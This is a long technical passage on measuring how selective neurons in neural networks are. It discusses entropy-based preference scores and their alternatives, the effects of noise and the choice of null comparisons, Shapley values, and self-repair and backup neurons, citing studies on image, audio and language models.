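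A serious weakness of the gap is that it is 0 both for E, which affects two outputs, and for A, which affects all four. Carbonneau and colleagues demonstrated this problem by gradually mixing pairs of properties until each unit depended equally on two. Several scores based on gaps fell to 0, the same value they would have if every unit depended equally on every property. The researchers concluded that DCI was the best of the scores they tested at telling these cases apart, because it reaches 0 only when all the importances are equal.

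Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, use the largest share instead, because the gap ignores everything below the top two values. They rescale it so that an even row scores 0:

rescaled largest share = (largest share − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

They also remove inactive units first, which deals with cases like C. This measure separates A (0) from E (0.33), but it doesn't depend on how the rest of the impact is divided, so neuron D and a neuron with effects (5, 3, 0, 0) both score 0.50.

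*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) proposes "exclusivity", the largest value minus the root mean square of all the others. For a given total, the root mean square is lowest when the other values are equal, so exclusivity rewards an even spread among them, whereas an entropy-based score penalizes it. Exclusivity therefore meets Sepliarskaia and colleagues' demand. Julka and colleagues still list 1 − entropy among the strengths of DCI, because it can express degrees of mixing that a gap can't.

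An older modularity score compares the squares of the other values with the square of the largest:

modularity = 1 − (sum of the other squared values) / ((*K* − 1) × largest value squared)

This score is very lenient. A neuron with half of its impact on one output and 5% on each of ten others scores 0.99. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too optimistic in most of their experiments and traced this to dividing by the largest value.

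Here are all five measures, computed from the shares of four neurons:

| Measure | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (5, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference value | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled largest share | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Exclusivity | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Only the preference value ranks D below both (4, 4, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 0, 0). The other measures rank D first or tied for first.

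Such disagreements affect real comparisons. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and found that different scores don't always agree on which representations are disentangled. Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 versions of one model by each score, and for some pairs of scores the rankings were weakly related or reversed. Not all of this comes from the choice between entropy and its alternatives, because the scores also differ in which property they measure, such as completeness or disentanglement, and in how they estimate the underlying matrix.

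None of the replacements is better for every purpose, but reporting the largest share next to the preference value answers most of the objection and takes almost no extra work. The pair (preference value, largest share) is (0.23, 0.625) for D, (0.50, 0.50) for E and (0.52, 0.625) for the neuron with effects (5, 3, 0, 0). A low preference value with a high largest share indicates one main output and many small side effects. For the neuron with 50,000 outputs, the pair is (0.44, 0.50), and the second number shows that a single output receives half of the impact.

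## Telling a real preference from noise

The effects in the invented table are exact, but researchers have to estimate a real neuron's effects from a sample of inputs. Even if neuron B truly affects only output 1, its measured row might be (8.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) instead of (8, 0, 0, 0). The network usually gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, so the error comes from the choice of inputs. B may raise output 2 slightly on some inputs and lower it slightly on others, and in a finite sample the rises and falls almost never cancel exactly. The typical size of the error is the standard error:

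standard error = standard deviation of the effect across inputs / √(number of inputs)

Taking absolute values makes measurement errors look like influence. Suppose a neuron has no average effect on any of 100 outputs, and each effect is measured with a standard error of 1. The signed errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically around 10 in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, their absolute values average √(2/π), or about 0.80, and add up to an impact score of about 80.

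### The score of a neuron with no effect

Noise also gives such a neuron a preference value. Suppose the errors on *K* outputs are independent and normal, with the same standard error. Its size doesn't affect the shares, so we can set it to 1. If *x*ⱼ is the absolute effect on output *j* and *S* is the sum of all the *x*ⱼ, the entropy in natural logarithms is

*H* = ln *S* − (Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln *x*ⱼ) / *S*

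For a standard normal error, *x* averages 0.798 and *x* ln *x* averages 0.046. With many outputs, the sums are close to *K* times these averages, so

*H* ≈ ln *K* + ln 0.798 − 0.046/0.798 ≈ ln *K* − 0.28

expected preference value ≈ 0.28 / ln *K*

This gives an expected value of 0.06 for 100 outputs and 0.03 for GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Using more inputs doesn't lower the expected value, because it shrinks all the errors by the same factor and leaves the shares equally uneven. The expected value is higher if some outputs are noisier than others.

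The formula gives values that are too high for short rows. With four outputs, the average is about 0.16, and individual values commonly differ from it by 0.1 or more. Neuron D's preference value of 0.23 would therefore not be evidence of a real preference if its effects were no larger than their standard errors.

### How noise hides a real preference

Noise does more damage to the score of a truly selective neuron. Suppose a neuron affects one output out of 100, and the effect is ten times the standard error, which is large enough to detect easily. The absolute errors on the other 99 outputs still add up to about 99 × 0.80 = 79 standard errors. The affected output therefore gets only 11% of the total, and the preference value is about 0.09 instead of 1.

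Squaring the effects before computing the shares greatly reduces the share due to noise. The true effect then counts as 100 and the noise on the other outputs adds up to about 99, so the affected output gets about half of the total.

The entropy of a row of effects can be far too high, because the outputs that the neuron doesn't affect always get a positive share. The usual problem with entropy is that it comes out too low. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that this tends to happen when entropy is estimated directly from a limited number of observations. In a count of animals, for example, a rare species may not turn up.

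### More inputs, and intervals around the estimates

The first remedy is to use more inputs, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. For the neuron that affects one output out of 100:

| Number of inputs | True effect, in standard errors | Share of the affected output | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 times as many | 100 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
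| 10,000 times as many | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The next step is to put a confidence interval around each effect. The bootstrap does this by drawing inputs from the sample at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and then recomputing the neuron's row. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each output form its interval. Each draw should keep an input's effects on all outputs together, because their errors are often correlated. If some inputs share a source, such as several recordings of one speaker, the researcher should draw speakers, with all their recordings, instead of individual recordings. If the researcher has stored the effects for each input, the bootstrap requires no further runs of the network.

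A bootstrap interval for the preference value itself can be badly wrong. Each bootstrap draw adds noise to the noise already in the sample, so the bootstrapped values in the example centre on about 0.08, further from the true value of 1 than the original estimate. The interval measures how much the score would vary across similar samples, but it doesn't correct the bias they share.

### Removing the noise before computing shares

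A noise floor sets every effect below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 4.5 of the 99 unaffected outputs still pass by chance, and the affected output gets 48% of the total. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors removes nearly all the noise in a row of 100 outputs. *Shrinkage* moves every effect towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Shrinking by two standard errors reduces the true effect from 10 standard errors to 8 but leaves very little of the noise, so the affected output gets 83% of the total.

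A high floor also removes real effects. Suppose a neuron affects all 100 outputs equally, by two standard errors each. Only about seven of its measured effects will exceed a floor of 3.5 standard errors, and its preference value will be almost 0.6 instead of 0. A floor therefore works well for neurons with a few large effects and badly for those with many small ones. A useful check is to compute the score with two or three different floors and see whether the answer changes.

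Another method, which needs no threshold, is to subtract the squared standard error from the square of each measured effect. The square of a measured effect is too large by that amount on average, so the subtraction gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared effect. Some of the estimates will be negative, so they can't be used to compute an entropy, but they can be used to estimate the total squared effect and one output's contribution to it.

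Requiring a minimum impact excludes neurons like C, whose preference value is 1 but whose only effect is 0.08. If the standard error is 0.05, that effect could easily be noise. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of living neurons, applies this kind of rule to response selectivity. Its index compares activity in two types of trial on a scale from −1 to 1, and its intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap draws. The researchers discarded any value whose interval was wider than 0.66 or whose total activity was below 0.1 impulses.

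The sum of absolute effects is a poor test of whether a neuron has passed the minimum. In the example with 100 outputs, the selective neuron's sum is about 89 standard errors, which is hard to tell apart from that of a neuron with no effect, which averages 80 with a standard deviation of 6. The selective neuron's sum of squares is about 200, while a neuron with no effect averages about 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The sum of squares is therefore a better test of whether a neuron has any effect, even if absolute values are better for reporting the effect's size.

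### Comparing a score with a null distribution

A null distribution shows which scores would occur if the claim were false. To test whether a neuron has any average effect, a researcher can randomly reverse the sign of the neuron's whole row on each input. This keeps the sizes of the effects and their correlations but removes any consistent direction. Averaging the rows and computing the score gives one draw from the null distribution, and repeating the procedure with new random signs gives the rest. In the running example, the preference value of 0.09 is about four standard deviations above the 0.06 expected from noise, even though it looks small.

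*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula for turning such draws into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of null scores)

The added 1 keeps p above zero. With 20 draws the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 draws it is 0.0099. The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number. The same problem arises with neurons. Testing 10,000 neurons at the 5% level should produce about 500 false discoveries even if none of the neurons does anything.

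The choice of null matters as much as the arithmetic. The same paper trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. Guessing was too easy a standard, since even a random network passes on some information about its input.

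To claim that a set of neurons is special, researchers usually compare it with random sets of the same size. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) did this for 140 image-network channels that seemed sensitive to a visual illusion. Ablating them reduced the network's response to the illusion by 43.8%. In 500 trials with random channels, the average reduction was 4.7%, but the standard deviation was 12.6 percentage points, and 95% of the results lay between −21% and +28%. The 43.8% reduction was still statistically significant (p = 0.008), but a single random set would have been a poor comparison because it could have given almost any result in that range. Ablating random sets can also do no harm, as with a general audio model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), so the effect has to be measured for each network.

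A random set of the same size may still not be a fair comparison, because it can differ from the chosen set in its layers or in how active its neurons are. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which removes 1,000 individual weights from a language model, matches its comparison set more closely. Within each weight matrix, the researchers sorted the weights into ten groups by size, counted the chosen weights in each group, and drew the same number of other weights from that group.

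*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests whether features that respond to a single token do more damage when ablated merely because they are more active. These features are combinations of neurons that a separate network has learned to pick out. The researchers divided the features into quarters by activation. Even features in the least active quarter did more damage to the logits than random controls at the same positions in the text. The difference was larger in the most active quarter, so activity explains part of the damage.

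A null can also do damage of its own. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares the ablation of whole blocks in image classifiers with shuffled disturbances of the same size. In the first layer of one model, DeiT, the shuffled disturbance lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the real ablation by only 1.4. The researchers therefore tried a second null for MambaVision, which reversed signs at random but kept the size of every channel's value, and the results were closely similar. Ablating a single MambaVision block did no unusual damage to accuracy compared with either null. Almost every block did differ from its null in the log probability of the right answer, but the differences were small. A finding of no difference therefore applies to the output measured and may not hold for a finer one.

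### Two halves of the data

Another check is to split the inputs at random into two halves, compute the neuron's row in each, and see whether the rows agree. Similar preference values are weak evidence of a real preference, since a neuron with no effect on 100 outputs will score about 0.06 in both halves. For such a neuron, the same output will rank first in both halves only about once in 100 tries. In the running example, the true effect is still seven standard errors in each half, so the affected output will almost always rank first in both.

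The halves also give an estimate of an output's squared effect that doesn't require a standard error. The product of its measured effects in the two halves equals the true squared effect on average, because the errors in the two halves are independent and their product averages zero.

### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

Splitting the data is essential when a researcher uses the results to decide which outputs or neurons to study. Of 10,000 neurons with no effect on an output, the one with the largest measured effect will typically be nearly four standard errors above zero, but its average effect on new inputs would be zero. The same happens when someone picks the ten words that a neuron seems to affect most and reports its effect on them from the same data, because the noise that got those words picked also exaggerates the reported effect.

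In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (2014), Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser show how large this error can be. Many neurons in the brain's visual areas respond most to lines at a particular angle. A common index of this preference subtracts the response at the perpendicular angle from the response at the best angle, then divides by the response at the best angle. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a neuron that responded equally to every angle, with ten noisy trials in each direction. Its index should have been 0 but came out at 0.58, because the "best" angle was the one where noise had raised the response most. An index that combined the responses to all the angles was much closer to zero.

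Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call using the same data for selection and testing "double dipping". In a simulation described by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a true difference of zero came out significant at the 1% level when the same data were used to choose the brain region and to test it. The distortion disappeared with independent data. Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reports that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found double dipping in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in a single year.

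Grouping neurons can also make noise look like a real effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, then split the neurons into groups by how active each was at the start. The least active neurons seem to increase their activity and the most active to reduce it. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because neurons that happened to be measured low the first time tend to be measured higher the second time.

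### When there are only two classes

Comparing against random sets of neurons matters most when the network has only two possible answers. The preference value is then always 0, because one answer gains whatever probability the other loses, so only the direction of the change can be measured. Ablating almost any set of neurons will push the decision one way or the other, so a set can look like neurons for "ill" just because ablating it makes the model choose "ill" less often.

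In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had to tell real preferences from noise in eight models that accept speech as well as text. The models received recordings of people describing a picture of a kitchen, transcripts of the recordings, or both, and classified each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. The researchers ran every item with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, so that any fixed bias toward the letter A or B would cancel out.

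To find candidate neurons, the researchers took 15 recordings per class that a model had classified correctly and confidently. They measured how often each neuron was active in each class, then built a set for each class from the neurons that were active more often in that class by the largest margins. Each set held 0.5% of the model's neurons, or about 2,200 to 23,600 depending on the model. Five models were reliable enough for this step, and they produced 24 sets across the different input types. The researchers then zeroed the neurons in each set while the model classified 107 recordings of other people.

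For every set they drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They compared two measures: the change in the average probability of "impaired", and the change in its log-odds, the logit of "impaired" minus the logit of "healthy". The test for each measure was

t = (real effect − mean of the random effects) / (standard deviation of the random effects × √(1 + 1/20))

A set passed only if both measures were significant after correction for the 24 sets and the effect was in the predicted direction. Zhao and colleagues used a t-test because the rank-based p-value can't go below 0.048 with 20 random sets, which is too high to survive the correction unless nearly every set reaches it. The t-test assumes that the random effects are roughly normal, so they also counted the sets whose effect was beyond the effects of all 20 of their random sets. They found nine among the 24,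 when about one would be expected by chance.

Seven of the 24 sets passed, from three of the five models. Four of them shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while the average shift from their random sets was at most 0.17. In Kimi-Audio, ablating one set of "healthy" neurons changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

The random sets were still an easy comparison in one respect, because the selection method favours neurons with particular patterns of activity. So for each of the eight sets with the strongest effects, the researchers drew another 20 sets, matched in every layer on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. The effects of these matched sets varied much more. One selected set in Qwen3-Omni-30B produced a shift of 1.77, while its matched sets averaged −0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.76, which gives t = 2.5.

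Six of the eight passed this harder test, including the four largest. One that failed was a set of "impaired" neurons in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Ablating it moved the log-odds by 0.83 in the predicted direction, but ablating equally active neurons moved them by an average of 1.60 in the opposite direction.

The evidence from this second test is moderate. The eight p-values were 0.010, 0.013, 0.020, 0.030, 0.033, 0.033, 0.035 and 0.15. Zhao and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the *k*th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The seventh, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.044, so the first seven are significant. Even the smallest would fail a stricter correction that multiplies each p-value by eight. The smallest also belongs to the set with the wrong relative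 direction. Without it, the other six would still pass, but narrowly. The comparison also somewhat favours the eight sets, because the researchers chose them for their large effects on the same test recordings.

A second collection of recordings, which people had made on their own devices, independently supports this result. Three of the four largest sets, with the same neurons as before, also passed the test against random sets on these recordings.

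Zhao and colleagues also explain why they treated each set, rather than each recording, as one observation. When they instead tested across recordings whether a random set differed from the other random sets, 75 to 95% of the random sets differed significantly. Any two sets of neurons have at least slightly different effects, and a test with enough recordings will detect the difference. Bootstrapping the inputs has the same limit, because it can show that an effect isn't zero but not that it is unusual for a set of that size.

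Asking a question unrelated to the diagnosis helps show whether the neurons are specific to it. The researchers asked the models whether the speaker was male or female and ablated seven of the sets again. Ablating six of them changed no decisions about gender. This is weak evidence of specificity because the models gave their original answers nearly all the probability, but for five of the seven sets, the log-odds also moved no more than with random sets.

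The neurons mostly control which answer the model favours, not how well it tells patients apart. For the four largest sets, adding one constant to every recording's log-odds accounts for 61 to 91% of the mean squared change, and the recordings' order from least to most impaired stays much the same. A simple classifier trained on the selected neurons' activations ranked an impaired speaker above a healthy one 92 to 97% of the time, but classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well, so information about impairment was also widely available outside the selected neurons.

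Larger sets of neurons didn't always have larger effects. When the researchers doubled the size of the Kimi-Audio set that had changed 88% of the answers, its effect on the probability of "impaired" fell from 0.27 to 0.06, so the added neurons cancelled most of the original neurons' effect.

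## When other neurons cover for the one removed

Interactions between neurons, like the cancellation in Kimi-Audio, also distort the rows of single neurons. Measuring on more inputs doesn't correct this distortion, because the measured effects are already accurate. The interaction that matters most for a preference value is backup, in which other neurons already perform the removed neuron's function or take it over after the removal.

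Suppose neuron F adds 5 to outputs 1 and 2, and neuron G adds 5 to output 1 whenever F is off:

| Neurons switched on | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| F only | 5 | 5 |
| G only | 5 | 0 |
| F and G | 5 | 5 |

Ablating F in the intact network leaves only G, so the effect is (5 − 5, 5 − 0) = (0, 5). F's preference value is 1, although F acts equally on both outputs. Ablating G alone changes nothing, so G's impact score is 0. The column for output 1 contains two zeros, as if neither neuron supported it.

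The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages what a neuron adds over all the orders in which we could switch the neurons on. Here there are two orders:

F first: (5, 5) − (0, 0) = (5, 5)

G first, then F: (5, 5) − (5, 0) = (0, 5)

Shapley values of F = average = (2.5, 5)

The shares are 1/3 and 2/3, their entropy is 0.918 bits, and the preference value is 1 − 0.918/1 = 0.08. G's Shapley values are (2.5, 0), so the two neurons' values add up to the intact outputs, (5, 5).

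The two preference values have different uses. Someone who wants to delete F needs the ablation, which correctly predicts that only output 2 will change. The Shapley values measure how much each neuron contributes to each output, and they divide the credit for output 1 equally between F and G. Ablating F after removing G shows what F does when nothing covers for it, and gives (5, 5) and a preference value of 0.

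### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin's 2000 paper on localization and specialization was mainly about this problem. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues ablate many different sets of neurons and record the network's performance on a task each time, as a fraction of its intact performance. Their Performance Prediction Algorithm then looks for one contribution per neuron and one curve *f* such that

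predicted performance = *f*(sum of the contributions of the intact neurons)

The absolute values of the contributions must add up to 1, and the curve must never fall as the sum rises. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with random contributions.
2. Hold the contributions fixed and fit the curve. Sort the experiments by their sums, find the never-falling curve that comes closest to the measured performances, and smooth it.
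3. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the squared prediction error. Rescale them so that their absolute values add up to 1 again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops shrinking.

The curve lets the algorithm account for neurons that cover for each other. For output 1 in the example, F and G can each contribute 0.5 if the curve reaches full performance at 0.5 and stays flat after that. For output 2, F contributes 1 and G contributes 0. F's row is then (0.5, 1), which gives a preference value of 0.08, the same as its Shapley values give. The specialization index described earlier was designed for rows of this kind.

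The researchers tested the algorithm on their ten-neuron network, which they had designed by hand to be difficult to analyze. They measured the network's performance by the activity of neuron 10, which also fed back into the network. Neuron 8 worked only if neurons 2 and 3 were both on. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant, so removing one neuron at a time did not reveal their contributions. The algorithm found these contributions after ten rounds, using only 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Some of the 64 removed few neurons and others removed almost all of them. On a test set of 230 combinations, the algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.9978 with the measured performance.

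It did about as well on three networks evolved to control simulated foraging agents, with correlations between 0.992 and 0.9999. It assigned the motor neurons contributions near zero in the agent that had a position sensor, and substantial contributions in the two agents that relied on feedback from their motor neurons to remember what they were doing. Both results agreed with earlier analyses of the same networks.

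But one rising curve can't describe every interaction. Suppose a network works if two neurons are both on or both off, and fails if only one is on. To predict failure with only one on, the algorithm would have to give each neuron a negative contribution. The sum of the two would be even lower, so the algorithm would wrongly predict failure with both on. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also expected networks with more redundancy to need larger training sets.

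### Shapley values from sampled orders

Shapley values require no assumption about how neurons interact. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify them by three requirements: a neuron that never changes the output gets zero, two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values, and a neuron's value for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its values for each. Only Shapley values meet all three while dividing the whole output among the neurons.

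These requirements don't guarantee that the values will be useful for every purpose. Here are three ways in which two neurons can interact:

| Pair | Both on | Only first on | Only second on | Both off | Effects of single ablations | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Matched pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Brake and accelerator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

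Ghorbani and Zou use the matched pair as an example of an interaction that Shapley values take into account. The values do reflect the interaction, but each neuron does as much harm when switched on first as it does good when switched on second, so its average is zero. Both neurons would therefore appear irrelevant in a list of Shapley values, although removing either one would break the network.

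The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. *n* neurons have 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers sample random orders in which to remove them. One order requires about *n* runs and gives one sample for every neuron. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer, 1,000 orders would require about 17 million runs, each on a batch of images.

Ghorbani and Zou reduced this computation with two shortcuts. They stopped evaluating an order once they had turned off so many filters that accuracy was negligible, and counted the remaining contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged among the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. Stopping the sampling early reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters, and stopping each order early reduced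 the computation by nearly another factor of ten.

In Inception-v3, fixing the 10 highest-ranked filters at their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Fixing 20 random filters had no effect. The ranking therefore finds important filters, but this test doesn't show whether ranking by single ablations, which takes less compute, would have found them too.

A much smaller network shows how far the two methods can disagree. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a 19-neuron network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They removed each neuron and each of the 51 connections individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. This took more than a million games, with 16 for each of about 70,000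 combinations.

Removing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, yet the neuron had the highest Shapley value of any. Cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection. But removing the whole neuron, including the loop, did no harm.

The brake-and-accelerator pattern explains this. Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. If only the loop is cut, neuron 0 becomes so active that the agent stops playing. Cutting only the connection from −4 is harmless, and cutting both restores the score. The loop therefore had a large positive Shapley value, and the connection from −4 had a large negative one. Neuroscientists call recovery after a second injury a paradoxical lesion effect.

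Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured interactions directly:

interaction = joint value of the pair − value of each neuron or connection when the other is off

For F and G on output 1, this is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5, which indicates redundancy. For the brake and accelerator, it is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1, which indicates synergy. In the game network, the loop and the connection from −4 had the strongest synergy of any pair. These estimates are rougher because testing every pair took so much work that the researchers could use only 100 orders.

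They conclude that single ablations give biased estimates of causal contributions. That is fair if a neuron's contribution means its share of the credit. But the single ablation of neuron 0 correctly predicted the effect of deleting that neuron, which leaves the score almost unchanged.

A single score per neuron can't show which outputs the neuron affects. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to give each neuron or other unit a contribution map, with one Shapley value for every number in the output. For F, the map is (2.5, 5). For a network that generates images, the map is the size of an image. One run produces all the outputs, so the map needs no more runs than a single score. We can compute an impact score and preference value from the map as from any other row.

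Dixit and colleagues applied the method to networks ranging from small classifiers to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with expert subnetworks. They found that some experts were specific to particular languages and that regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, concentrates a network's computation in a few hub units.

### Self-repair in language models

Backup also occurs in language models not designed for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They resampled the output of one attention layer at a time and compared the layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with its total effect, which includes the reactions of later layers. The total effect was often smaller, although breaking a layer might be expected to disrupt later ones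 too.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes two ways a model compensated for an ablation. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when there was less to counteract. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backup came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

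At that rate, a component that directly adds 10 to the top answer appears to add only 3. If later layers repaired one output but not another, a row of (10, 10) would become (3, 10), and its preference value would rise from 0 to 0.22. McGrath and colleagues measured only the top answer, so their experiment doesn't show how often repair is this uneven.

If a dormant backup takes over, the ablated component had been supplying the output. But if a later neuron was already cancelling 7 of the 10, the component's net contribution was only 3 before the ablation, and the ablation measured it correctly.

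Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation is the usual explanation. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false or true twin. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these core neurons from their natural values towards their values on the twin:

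value = midpoint + λ × (natural value − midpoint)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its natural value, at 0 it has the same value for both twins, and at −1 it has the twin's value. Setting it to zero or to its mean also corresponds to some λ, but that λ varies from prompt to prompt.

They then measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the verdict at each setting. If a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

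contribution = own part + slope × λ

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes therefore counteracted the core neurons all along and simply stopped when the signal was gone. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly this one task and picked units whose output weights favour or suppress words for "true" and "false".

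Other evidence does suggest dormant backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the GPT-2 Small task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

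No measurement of single components in the intact network can reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant one can look exactly like an irrelevant component: its activation, gradient and ablation effect can all be the same. They therefore score each candidate by

growth = size of its effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect in the intact network

For example, G's effect on output 1 grows from 0 to 5 when F is removed. This method requires two runs per candidate and input, plus two that all candidates share. It separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method identifies backups for particular heads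 rather than just heads that matter more in any damaged network.

Dormant backups and counterweights can look identical in an ordinary ablation. Suppose G is a counterweight whose own part is 5 and whose slope is −5. It contributes 0 when F's signal is intact and 5 when the signal is gone, as a dormant backup could. Only a partial ablation can distinguish them. With F's signal at half strength, G would contribute 2.5, while a dormant backup might still contribute 0. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit followed straight lines, and all seven were counterweights.

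Both responses can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one by one, ten heads that Pythia-410M uses to retrieve earlier text. The backup response grew while the heads that normally suppress copying weakened, and by the tenth removal almost no suppression was left.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by removing it and observing that the answer changes, but this doesn't show how many of the neurons were needed. Qin and colleagues found three neurons whose joint removal made a model unable to name the capital of France. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when the input was noisy, then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took three neurons in Gemma-7B and 28 in a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family.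 Because this procedure never zeroes the third neuron without the first two, it doesn't show whether a smaller set would have been enough.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve neurons. The study built on a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz studied different neurons in smaller models and measured the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one alternative.

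The first experiment shows how zeroing can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive, with the sum of the single-neuron effects predicting the effects of zeroing subsets with an R² of 0.99. Zeroing the same neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations barely varied between questions. Like the neuron that is always at 1, they supplied a near-constant value that later layers relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

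The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the intermediate answer, "Simba", more probable than the final answer, "Scar". The same procedure made the intermediate answer more probable for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never did.

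| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest neurons that change the answer, by question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping sets that each change it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² of the additive prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
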